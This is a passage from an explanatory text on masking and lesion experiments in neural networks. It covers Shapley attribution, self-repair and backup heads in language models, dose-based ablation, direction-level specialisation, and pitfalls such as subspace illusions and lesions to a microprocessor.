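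A test for double dissociation can only find a division that the researchers have thought to test. Dager and colleagues compared real words with invented ones because theories of human speech make that distinction, but their network may be divided differently, for example between units that produce sounds and units that determine when to stop. It is therefore worth recording the kinds of errors as well as their number, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* does.

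## Why can masking an important unit change so little?

Masking an important unit can change little because another unit carries the same information, or because later units compensate for its missing signal. Either way, the unit can look as unimportant as one the network never uses. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by masking units in combination and, more recently, by changing a unit's signal gradually instead of deleting it.

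### When either of two units is enough

Suppose a bird classifier has two units, A and B, that both detect a robin's red breast. The classifier scores 1 if it recognises robins and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares a network that needs only one of the units with one that needs both.

| Units still working | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
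| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either unit is enough, a researcher who masks one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The Shapley value avoids this mistake. Earlier it divided a unit's variance among input variables, but it can also divide a network's performance among units. Instead of revealing variables one at a time, one masks units one at a time, and a unit's value is the average fall in the score at its turn:

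$$\phi_i = E_R\bigl[V(S_R) - V(S_R \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the order, $S_R$ is the set of units still working when unit $i$'s turn comes, and $V$ is the network's score with only those units working. If A is masked first, the score falls by 0 when A is masked and by 1 when B is masked. If B is masked first, these values are swapped. Averaged over the two orders, each unit gets one half, and the two halves add up to the whole score.

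When both units are necessary, masking either one lowers the score by the full point, so the separate losses add up to 2. The Shapley values are still one half each. They measure how much a unit matters, but not whether it can replace its partner or depends on it. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the loss from masking both units, which is 1 in either network, with the sum of the separate losses, which is 0 if the units are interchangeable and 2 if both are necessary.

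### Masking many combinations

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced this use of the Shapley value for both brains and models. The main obstacle is that the number of combinations doubles with every additional unit. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm. There are 256 possible combinations of damage to these pairs, but laboratory results existed for only 31. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model on these results to predict the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variance in experiments left out of training, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking.

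Masking combinations can also reveal the reverse of redundancy, where a second mask repairs the damage done by the first. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. One output neuron stands for "do nothing". Masking it, along with all 11 of its connections, hardly affected the score. Cutting only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. This loop normally keeps the neuron's activation low. Without it, one of the neuron's inputs drives the activation up, and the player stands still. Cutting that input as well restored the score. The neuron came first in the Shapley ranking, although it had seemed irrelevant when masked alone.

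For large networks, researchers have to sample. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) ranked the 17,216 channels of the image classifier Inception-v3, masking each channel by replacing its output with its mean. Masking the top 10 channels lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and masking the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Masking 20 random channels did not change accuracy. The method also found the channels that mattered for a single class, such as zebras, more effectively than masking channels one at a time.

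Ghorbani and Zou saved computation by stopping each random order once accuracy had collapsed, and by concentrating on channels whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. The ranking still took 21 hours on 100 machines. It used about 3,000 random orders and usually masked fewer than 1,500 channels in each, which makes up to 4.5 million evaluations. The paper reports 45 million, which does not match these figures. Masking every channel once would take 17,216 evaluations.

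Even this method gives interchangeable channels little credit in a network that collapses so early. Suppose the network fails once a share $p$ of its channels is removed. A channel without a substitute shows its effect if it is removed before then, which has probability $p$. A channel with one substitute shows its effect only if it is removed before then and its substitute was removed even earlier, which has probability $p^2/2$. It therefore gets $p/2$ of the credit it would get without a substitute. If the network fails after losing 1,500 of its 17,216 channels, $p$ is about 0.087. The channel then gets about 4% of the credit, instead of the half it got in the two-unit example, so a low Shapley value in a large network doesn't rule out redundancy.

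Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to much larger components. Each of the 32 layers in the language model Mixtral 8x7B has eight alternative feed-forward networks, called "experts", and a router that chooses among them for each piece of text. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 14%, from about 65%. Removing one of the highest contributors lowered accuracy by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. Dixit and colleagues interpret the mild effect of removing the 70 experts as a sign of redundancy, but those experts may simply do little for arithmetic. If they were redundant, removing them together would lower accuracy by much more than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

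Training affects how widely a network spreads its functions. Dixit and colleagues also trained small digit classifiers with 200 neurons in the hidden layer. Removing the 40 most important neurons left an ordinary network with about 50% accuracy, but reduced networks trained with a penalty on large weights to chance accuracy.

### Self-repair in language models

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the model uses the final sum to score every possible next word. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to a word's score. Masking the component measures its total effect, which also includes any changes the mask causes in later layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because masking removes the component's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use.

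In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that masking a layer usually lowered the predicted word's score by less than the layer had contributed to it. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they masked attention layer 18. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when somebody cuts one off.

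Backup components can arise without dropout, since the Chinchilla model showed the effect and was trained without it. Other researchers had already seen such components in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout was the cause, because it trains a network to work with some units missing. This was plausible, as Ghorbani and Zou had found that an image classifier trained with dropout was more robust to the loss of its most important channels.

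Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in individual attention heads and on ordinary text. They measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in score} - \text{change in direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and masking it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. For the same head, the model sometimes recovered almost nothing and sometimes gave the right word a higher score than before the masking.

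Part of the recovery came from normalisation, which scales up all the scores when masking makes the final sum smaller. If the right word's score is 15, a divisor that is 2% smaller raises it by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but advised against treating the figure as precise.

Another part of the self-repair came from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a word's score and a later one, in response, subtracts $0.7x$, leaving a net gain of $0.3x$. Masking the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, although the component's direct effect was $x$. No other component has taken over the lost function. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. The researchers concluded that self-repair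 probably had no single clear explanation.

### Every mask as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all, and that it resembles anti-erasure. Deleting a unit tests the network with only one altered value of the unit's signal, so the result cannot show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or has been responding in proportion to it all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

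They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so that one was true and the other false. Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on the statement and $\tilde{a}$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + \tilde{a})/2$. A dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - \tilde{a}}{2}$$

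A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to the activation from the partner statement, as in counterfactual replacement.

Any fixed replacement value also corresponds to some dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
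|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the pair (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Activation from the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero more than reverses its signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. If the activations were 4.5 and 3.5 instead, zeroing the neuron would give doses of −8 and 8. Zeroing gives a dose between −1 and 1 only if the two activations have opposite signs or one of them is already zero. Replacing the activation with its mean over the whole dataset gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair. With either mask, the dose depends on the pair's activations, so the researcher doesn't control it by choosing the value.

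In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that had a large effect on the answer. They measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong answers, added it up over the two statements in a pair, and then set the core to a dose of −1:

| Model | Neurons in the core | Margin, intact | Margin, core at −1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
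| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Part of this loss comes from misleading information, as with any counterfactual replacement. If the margin falls steadily with the dose, a dose of 0 would reduce it by only half as much, or 26% to 28%.

At each dose of the core, the researchers then measured what later components contributed to the right answer. They gave a component the activation it had on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there, and recorded how far the margin fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution $E_r$ of component $r$ was close to a straight line:

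$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements, so $\text{own}_r$ must come from other sources. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay because it passes the core's signal on. They call one with a negative slope a counterweight because it opposes the signal.

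Suppose a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. In the intact model it contributes −0.8, which favours the wrong answer. It contributes 0.2 with the core at 0, and 1.2 with the core at −1. Its response to the core is the same at every dose. It pushes against the core, which helps when the core favours the wrong answer. A researcher who compared only the intact and masked models would see it change from harmful to helpful, and might mistake it for a backup that the damage had activated.

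The apparent repair can therefore be the loss of opposition that was already there before masking. In the intact model, the counterweights cancel part of the core's direct effect, so its net effect is smaller. Masking the core removes both its signal and that opposition, so the score falls by less than the direct effect.

If a backup switched on only when the core's signal fell below some level, its contribution would stay flat until that level and then change. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a component's range. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They could also partly predict the size of a slope from the model's weights alone, by comparing the direction the core writes in with the directions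 the later component reads (a rank correlation of 0.73). This fits the idea that the opposition exists before any masking, although the same comparison predicted the components' contributions in the intact model about equally well.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide separate evidence of opposition in unmasked models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer just before it. This correction was roughly proportional to the earlier layer's contribution. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where other researchers first documented backup heads, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of self-repair.

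The claim of Ahmad and colleagues has several limits:

- They tested true-or-false questions in detail, and only at the position in the text where the answer appears. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, but the other three heads remain unexplained.
- They chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may be quite different elsewhere in the models.
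- The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and beyond −1 the response levels off. Zeroing a neuron often produces a dose outside this range, so the law is least certain for one of the most common masks. Even within the range, five doses cannot exclude every gentle curve.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. The two results may be compatible, because deleting a whole head's output often makes the final sum smaller, while replacing a neuron's activation with another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

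### Masking the main circuit first

The dose method requires a core with a clear signal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start instead from a known set of important components. They mask this set and then look for other components that have become more important. With $D(u)$ for the size of the change in the model's output when one masks component $u$, and $D(u \mid S)$ for the change when the main set $S$ is already masked, the score is

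$$\text{growth}(u) = D(u \mid S) - D(u)$$

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads play a large part in supplying the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Masking all three lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Masking the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

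Gong and colleagues tested whether the growth score could distinguish these eight backups from the other heads among the 141 remaining. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head; guessing would give 0.5. The growth score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. When they instead masked other sets of three heads, chosen because masking them did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40, so identifying the backups depended on masking the right circuit.

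Measurements of the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup unit from a useless one. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless unit can have the same activation and gradient, and masking either one can have no effect. Any ranking based only on these quantities, including attribution patching, must then give them the same score. The two units behave differently only after the main circuit is removed.

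Gong and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring heads sustained the model's behaviour by masking the main heads and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these eight could not respond to the masking. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. The result for random heads varied a lot between sets of prompts.

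The method takes two measurements per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads, far fewer than a search through all combinations would need. But the researcher must already know the main circuit. The evidence is also weaker outside this example. Across 12 further tests, the rank correlation between the growth score and a component's measured share of the repair averaged only 0.123. The selected heads did better than random sets in all eight other models, but better than a stronger control in only five.

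The eight heads that Gong and colleagues describe as dormant contributed 0.57 before any masking, and their contribution grew gradually as more of the main heads were masked. A component with a large positive $\text{own}_r$ and a negative slope would also support the right answer in the intact model and support it more once the main heads were gone. Some "backups" and "counterweights" may therefore be the same components, even though the word "dormant" seems at odds with the idea of a standing opposition.

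### Reading a null result

Suppose masking unit A changes little. The invented scores below show four possible reasons, each involving a second unit, B. Freezing B means holding it at the activation it had in the intact network.

| Reason | Intact | A masked | A masked, B frozen | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses neither unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are copies, and either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
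| B is a backup that becomes active without A | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight to A | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

Masking A alone lowers the score by 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four cases, so it cannot distinguish the first two from each other, or the last two. Freezing B shows that A has a large direct effect in the last two cases. Masking both units then tells those two apart, because the total loss grows from 0.3 to 1 with a backup but stays at 0.3 with a counterweight. Masking both is also the only test that detects the copies. In a real network, one has to find B first, there may be dozens of units like it, and freezing them can produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally.

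A null result from masking one unit shows that the rest of the network can make the tested predictions without that unit's signal, provided the measurement is precise and the replacement removed the signal. The unit may still have contributed to those predictions when it was working, and masking similar units as well might change them.

The same caution applies to the spared function in a dissociation. If masking a set of colour units doesn't change a bird classifier's accuracy on the shape species, those units may still normally help it recognise shapes, because other units may take over when they are masked.

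## Can a network be specialised when its single units are not?

A network can be specialised even when its single units are not. Two functions can use separate directions in activation space while every unit takes part in both, so that masking any one unit damages both functions. Researchers have found this in masking experiments on small recurrent networks. The evidence from image and language models is weaker, because most of it concerns where information is located rather than whether the network relies on it. Researchers also have to search for these directions by optimisation, which can turn up a direction that seems to carry a function but doesn't.

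### Two units and a rotation

Suppose a layer of the bird classifier has only two units. Each photograph has a colour signal $c$, which is 1 for red birds and −1 for brown ones, and a shape signal $s$, which is 1 for long beaks and −1 for short ones. All four combinations are equally common. The activations are

$$a_1 = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The next layer recovers the colour as $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt{2} = c$ and the shape as $(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt{2} = s$. Colour and shape each explain half of each unit's variance, so the two units tie when ranked by their sensitivity to either feature.

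If a mask sets $a_1$ to zero, the recovered colour becomes $(c-s)/2$. This equals $c$ when the two signals differ, but it is 0 when they are the same, so the network's answer is then at chance. The network therefore gets 75% of the colours right and, by the same reasoning, 75% of the shapes.

A mask can also remove a direction. A direction $d$ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per unit, and removing it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

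$$a' = a - (d \cdot a)\,d$$

For $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the product $d \cdot a$ equals $c$. Removing this direction erases the colour signal and leaves the shape signal unchanged.

| What the mask removes | Colours right | Shapes right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 50% | 100% |
| Direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 100% | 50% |

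The last two rows show a perfect double dissociation, which masking whole units could not have revealed. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would turn the two directions into units, each with a single function.

Functions are more likely to correspond to single units in some parts of a network than in others. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give single neurons distinct roles. Nothing similar acts on the individual numbers in a transformer's running sum. This may be one reason Jamaa and colleagues found no selective damage when they masked such numbers in the outputs of transformer blocks.

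### Clusters of units in recurrent networks

Yang and colleagues (2019), who introduced the fractional task variance, found groups of whole units with separate functions. They trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or picking the stronger of two stimuli. For each unit, they measured how much its activation varied within each task. They clustered units with similar patterns of variance across the tasks, silenced one cluster at a time and tested the network on all 20 tasks.

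One cluster served the tasks that require an opposite response. In two other tasks, stimuli arrive through two input channels and the network has to ignore one channel. Silencing the units active mainly in one of these tasks made the network fail at that task, and silencing those active mainly in the other made it fail at the other instead. A third group of units was active in both, and silencing it impaired performance on all the tasks that involve choosing between stimuli.

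Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues trained networks with 256 combinations of settings. Some used softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of rectification, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Others used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or plain rectification had over five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh or a rectified version of it had only two, the minimum that the clustering algorithm allowed. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggested that networks without clusters might be better analysed through the joint activity of all their units.

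### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this idea with masks. They trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of these tasks and looked for separate functions at three levels:

- Units: each unit belongs to one task, to the other, or to neither.
- Rotations: the axes may turn, so that each new axis combines many units, but they stay at right angles to each other.
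- Linear maps: the axes may also stretch and skew, within a limit.

Each level includes the one before it. Skewing helps when two functions use directions that are, for example, 60 degrees apart, because no rotation can then give each function its own axis.

For a pair of tasks, the researchers trained a transformation that splits the network's 256 activations into a block for each task and a residual block for everything else. They trained it so that a linear read-out could produce each task's correct output from that task's block alone. To mask a block, they applied the transformation at every time step, set the block to zero and transformed back before the network continued. They tested each mask on 500 new trials per task.

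They summarised the damage in a double dissociation index. Let $\Delta_i^{sel}$ be the drop in accuracy on task $i$ when its own block is masked, and $\Delta_i^{col}$ the drop on task $i$ when the other task's block is masked. Then

$$\text{DDI} = \max\Bigl(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\; 0\Bigr)$$

The index compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the worse of the two side effects, so a single dissociation scores close to zero. Saha and colleagues give full accuracies for a separate experiment, in which ten tanh networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. These are the averages with a linear map:

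| Block masked | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The index for these averages is $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Masks over units or rotated axes scored near zero here at every block size the researchers tried. The last row shows that the residual block matters about equally for both tasks.

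The functions in these networks depended on blocks of around 15 dimensions rather than on single directions. The researchers also used regression to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for the colour. Each explained about 77% of the variance in its signal, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

In the networks trained on 11 tasks, the main comparison was between responding in the opposite direction and picking the stronger stimulus:

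| Level | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network has separate functions at every level, as Yang and colleagues would have predicted. In the tanh network, the separation is less complete and appears only after a rotation. The researchers count a response as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responds in random directions is right 20% of the time, and a clean separation would score around 0.8.

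Although the tanh network's index is 0.00, about 30% of its units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 74% in the softplus network. The index, which cannot go below zero, is 0.00 because silencing the top-ranked units did at least as much unintended damage as intended damage.

The table also makes the advantage of rotations look slightly larger than it is, because the researchers optimised the rotation but took the units straight from a ranking. When they optimised the choice of units too, the tanh network's index rose to 0.08, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.37 is the fairer measure of what a rotation adds. Some improvement from level to level is expected, since a more flexible transformation can do anything a less flexible one can.

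### Separate directions in image and language models

Saha and colleagues then applied the three levels to pretrained models. For images, they repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings and looked for one subspace that encodes the scene and another that encodes the style. They took each test image, found the 99 images nearest to it within a subspace, and counted how many showed the same scene or had the same style. They did not mask either subspace and test the model's performance.

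In the image classifier Swin-Base, assigning whole units to scene or style barely separated the two. Neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the scene subspace did. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for scenes were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, the ratios stayed near 1, so the method does not find a separation for arbitrary groupings. The method failed on the ResNet family, where the ratios hardly exceeded 1.2 even with a linear map.

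For language, one subspace was meant to encode grammar and the other meaning. The test was whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in each subspace had the same grammatical structure or was a paraphrase. In GPT-2 XL, subspaces made of whole units showed no advantage for their intended property. With a linear map, the meaning subspace was 95% less accurate than the grammar subspace at finding sentences with the same structure, and the grammar subspace was 79% less accurate than the meaning subspace at finding paraphrases.

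These results show that the information is separable, which is specialisation only in the weakest sense. The image tests used the layer just before the output, where information about painting style does little to help a classifier name objects. Removing the style subspace might therefore change none of the classifier's answers. The researchers say the natural next step is a behavioural test, such as whether removing the scene subspace impairs object recognition but not texture judgements.

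The results for language are compatible with the separate groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found, because a network can separate some functions by neuron and others only by direction. Grammar and meaning are also much more closely related than grammar and arithmetic, and the two studies looked at different parts of different models.

### Removing a direction from a language model

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a small language model, with 125 million parameters, in which masking a direction did have a measurable effect. Some of the model's feed-forward units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B", which makes a few of them readable. One unit in the first layer distinguishes punctuation and common function words, such as "the", from content words.

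Silencing this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. An increase in loss of 0.001 nats lowers the probability of the right word by about 0.1%. Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit that contributes to it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For the direction corresponding to a unit that detects sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

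Oskin concludes that researchers should mask directions instead of units in redundant networks, or they will underestimate how much a feature matters. But a random direction is a weak control, because the layer's output probably varies a lot along a distinction as common as function versus content words, and very little along most random directions. A better control would be to remove a direction with similar variance but a different meaning. The damage was also only moderately selective. It was 1.6 times as large at function words for the first direction, and 4.2 times as large in the relevant places for the second.

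### When do single neurons specialise?

Other recent work shows that single neurons can specialise without any special design when the data favour it. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a number from 60 inputs. The data came in 25 clusters. The first 25 inputs showed which cluster an example belonged to, the next 25 contained one useful input for each cluster, and the last ten were noise. For example, input 26 mattered only in cluster 1, and input 27 only in cluster 2.

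In such data, it isn't enough to learn which inputs are useful. The network also has to keep track of where each one applies, and a neuron can do this by combining a cluster's identity with that cluster's useful input. The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weight vector lay almost entirely in the plane of these two directions (a cosine of at least 0.9). They also measured how much of the neuron's activation energy, its mean squared activation, came from its own cluster:

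| Nonlinear function | Active neurons that are specialised | Specialised neurons with most of their energy in their own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% |

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two projections of the input, as many recent language models do. If the weights were randomly oriented, almost no neuron would count as specialised.

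In the GELU row, most of the active neurons had weights suited to a single cluster, but fewer than half of these responded mainly to that cluster, so a neuron's weights don't always show which inputs it responds to. Abedsoltan and colleagues scored neurons by their weights and activations, so their results don't show what masking the neurons would do. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, though, the amount of specialisation depended heavily on the nonlinear function. Their results also suggest that a network benefits from specialised neurons when different inputs call for different rules, which is a reason to expect such neurons in some networks and not in others.

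### Can the search create the separation?

A direction found by optimisation can pass a masking test without carrying the function in question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Unit 3 alone produces the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 is connected but always 0. Setting units 1 and 2 to zero together therefore leaves the output unchanged, even though this removes every direction in their plane. Removing only the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two units, reduces the output to 0 for every input. For an input of 4, the activations change from $(4, 0, 4)$ to $(2, -2, 4)$, and the output falls from 4 to $-4 + 4 = 0$. Removing this direction alone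 therefore makes it look indispensable.

The illusion arises because the direction varies with the input through unit 1 and can affect the output through unit 2. Removing the direction pushes unit 2 to a value it never normally takes, and this happens to cancel the signal from unit 3.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, then replaced the activation along that direction with its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They did this in one feed-forward layer and in the running sum just after it. The table shows how far the margin between the right and wrong names fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

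| What they replaced | Feed-forward layer | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction, without the part that later components don't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer did not make the model more likely to give the wrong name. The direction in the running sum passed both checks, so optimisation can also find directions that the model uses.

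Testing on new data does not expose the illusion. The researchers tested the directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were absent from the search, and the effect in the feed-forward layer remained. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A held-out test rules out a direction that works only on the examples used to find it, but an illusory direction passes because the correlation it depends on is also present in new examples.

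The 500 new trials per task that Saha and colleagues used therefore address only the concern about overfitting. Their other controls show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a double dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers had 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real ones. But these two controls would give the same results if the learned subspaces were illusory, because an illusory subspace also depends on a real correlation with the task, which shuffling destroys and a random map is unlikely to capture.

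Tasks that share a computation provide a better test. Picking the stronger stimulus requires much of the same computation with and without a delay. For this pair, the search's best index was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh. If the search could easily produce selective damage by combining unused directions, it should have done better here.

Two features of the method also make an illusion less likely than in GPT-2's feed-forward layer. First, the search mainly rewarded subspaces from which a read-out could produce the right answer, although the researchers kept whichever version scored best on an estimate of selective damage. Makelov and colleagues instead searched directly for an effect on the output. Second, all the information that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next passes through the activations that the researchers masked. Makelov and colleagues argue that illusions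 are less likely in the running sum, a similar bottleneck, because no signal can bypass it. The most direct check would be to remove from each subspace the directions that the network's own weights barely read, and see whether the double dissociation remains.

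## When does selective damage fail to show specialisation?

Selective damage fails to show specialisation when something other than a division of labour makes it selective. One function may be harder than the others and fail first. The masked units may supply something general that only some of the tested functions need. Researchers may have chosen the units because masking them caused the damage they then report. Or the mask may be so large that almost any mask of its size would cause similar damage. Some of these errors can produce a double dissociation as easily as a single one.

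### Transistors that stop one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the logic of lesions on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers fully understand. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. They simulated the 6502's 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the processor never drew the first frame.

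| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the total.) No transistor in this chip is dedicated to a game. Each is part of a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. Donkey Kong presumably failed when its opening needed an operation that the other two openings did not. By the usual reasoning, though, the 186 transistors that stopped only one game would be specialists, and any two that stopped different games would form a double dissociation.

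The dissociations are real, since the damaged chip starts two games and not the third, but it is a mistake to name the transistor's function after the game that fails. Testing more games would expose the mistake. Suppose that a transistor is needed for an operation that each game uses with a probability of 10%, and that disabling it stopped exactly one of the first three games. The chance that 27 further games would all still start is $0.9^{27}$, or about 6%.

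Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single computation as a more efficient remedy. If the processor only repeated one arithmetic operation, damage would show which transistors that operation needs. The same approach works for a neural network. Suppose that masking some neurons in a language model harms addition but not grammar. If those neurons only copy digits from the question, the masked model will also fail to repeat a telephone number, which requires no addition.

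The comparison with neural networks is limited, though. Engineers designed the processor before anybody wrote these games, and a game's instructions are stored outside it. But training adjusts a network's units to the tasks themselves, so some units could become dedicated to one task. The experiment shows that lesions can make components look specialised when they aren't, but it doesn't measure how often this is true of the units that look specialised in a trained network.

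Larger lesions might be more informative. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip could roughly separate its function from others, though they don't regard that as understanding the machine. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* gives a more hopeful account of working module by module, since a description of every module and its connections might satisfy an electrical engineer. But nobody knows in advance what the modules of a brain are, and the same is true of most trained networks.

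### The harder task fails first

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Nobody would conclude from this that the knee is only for running.

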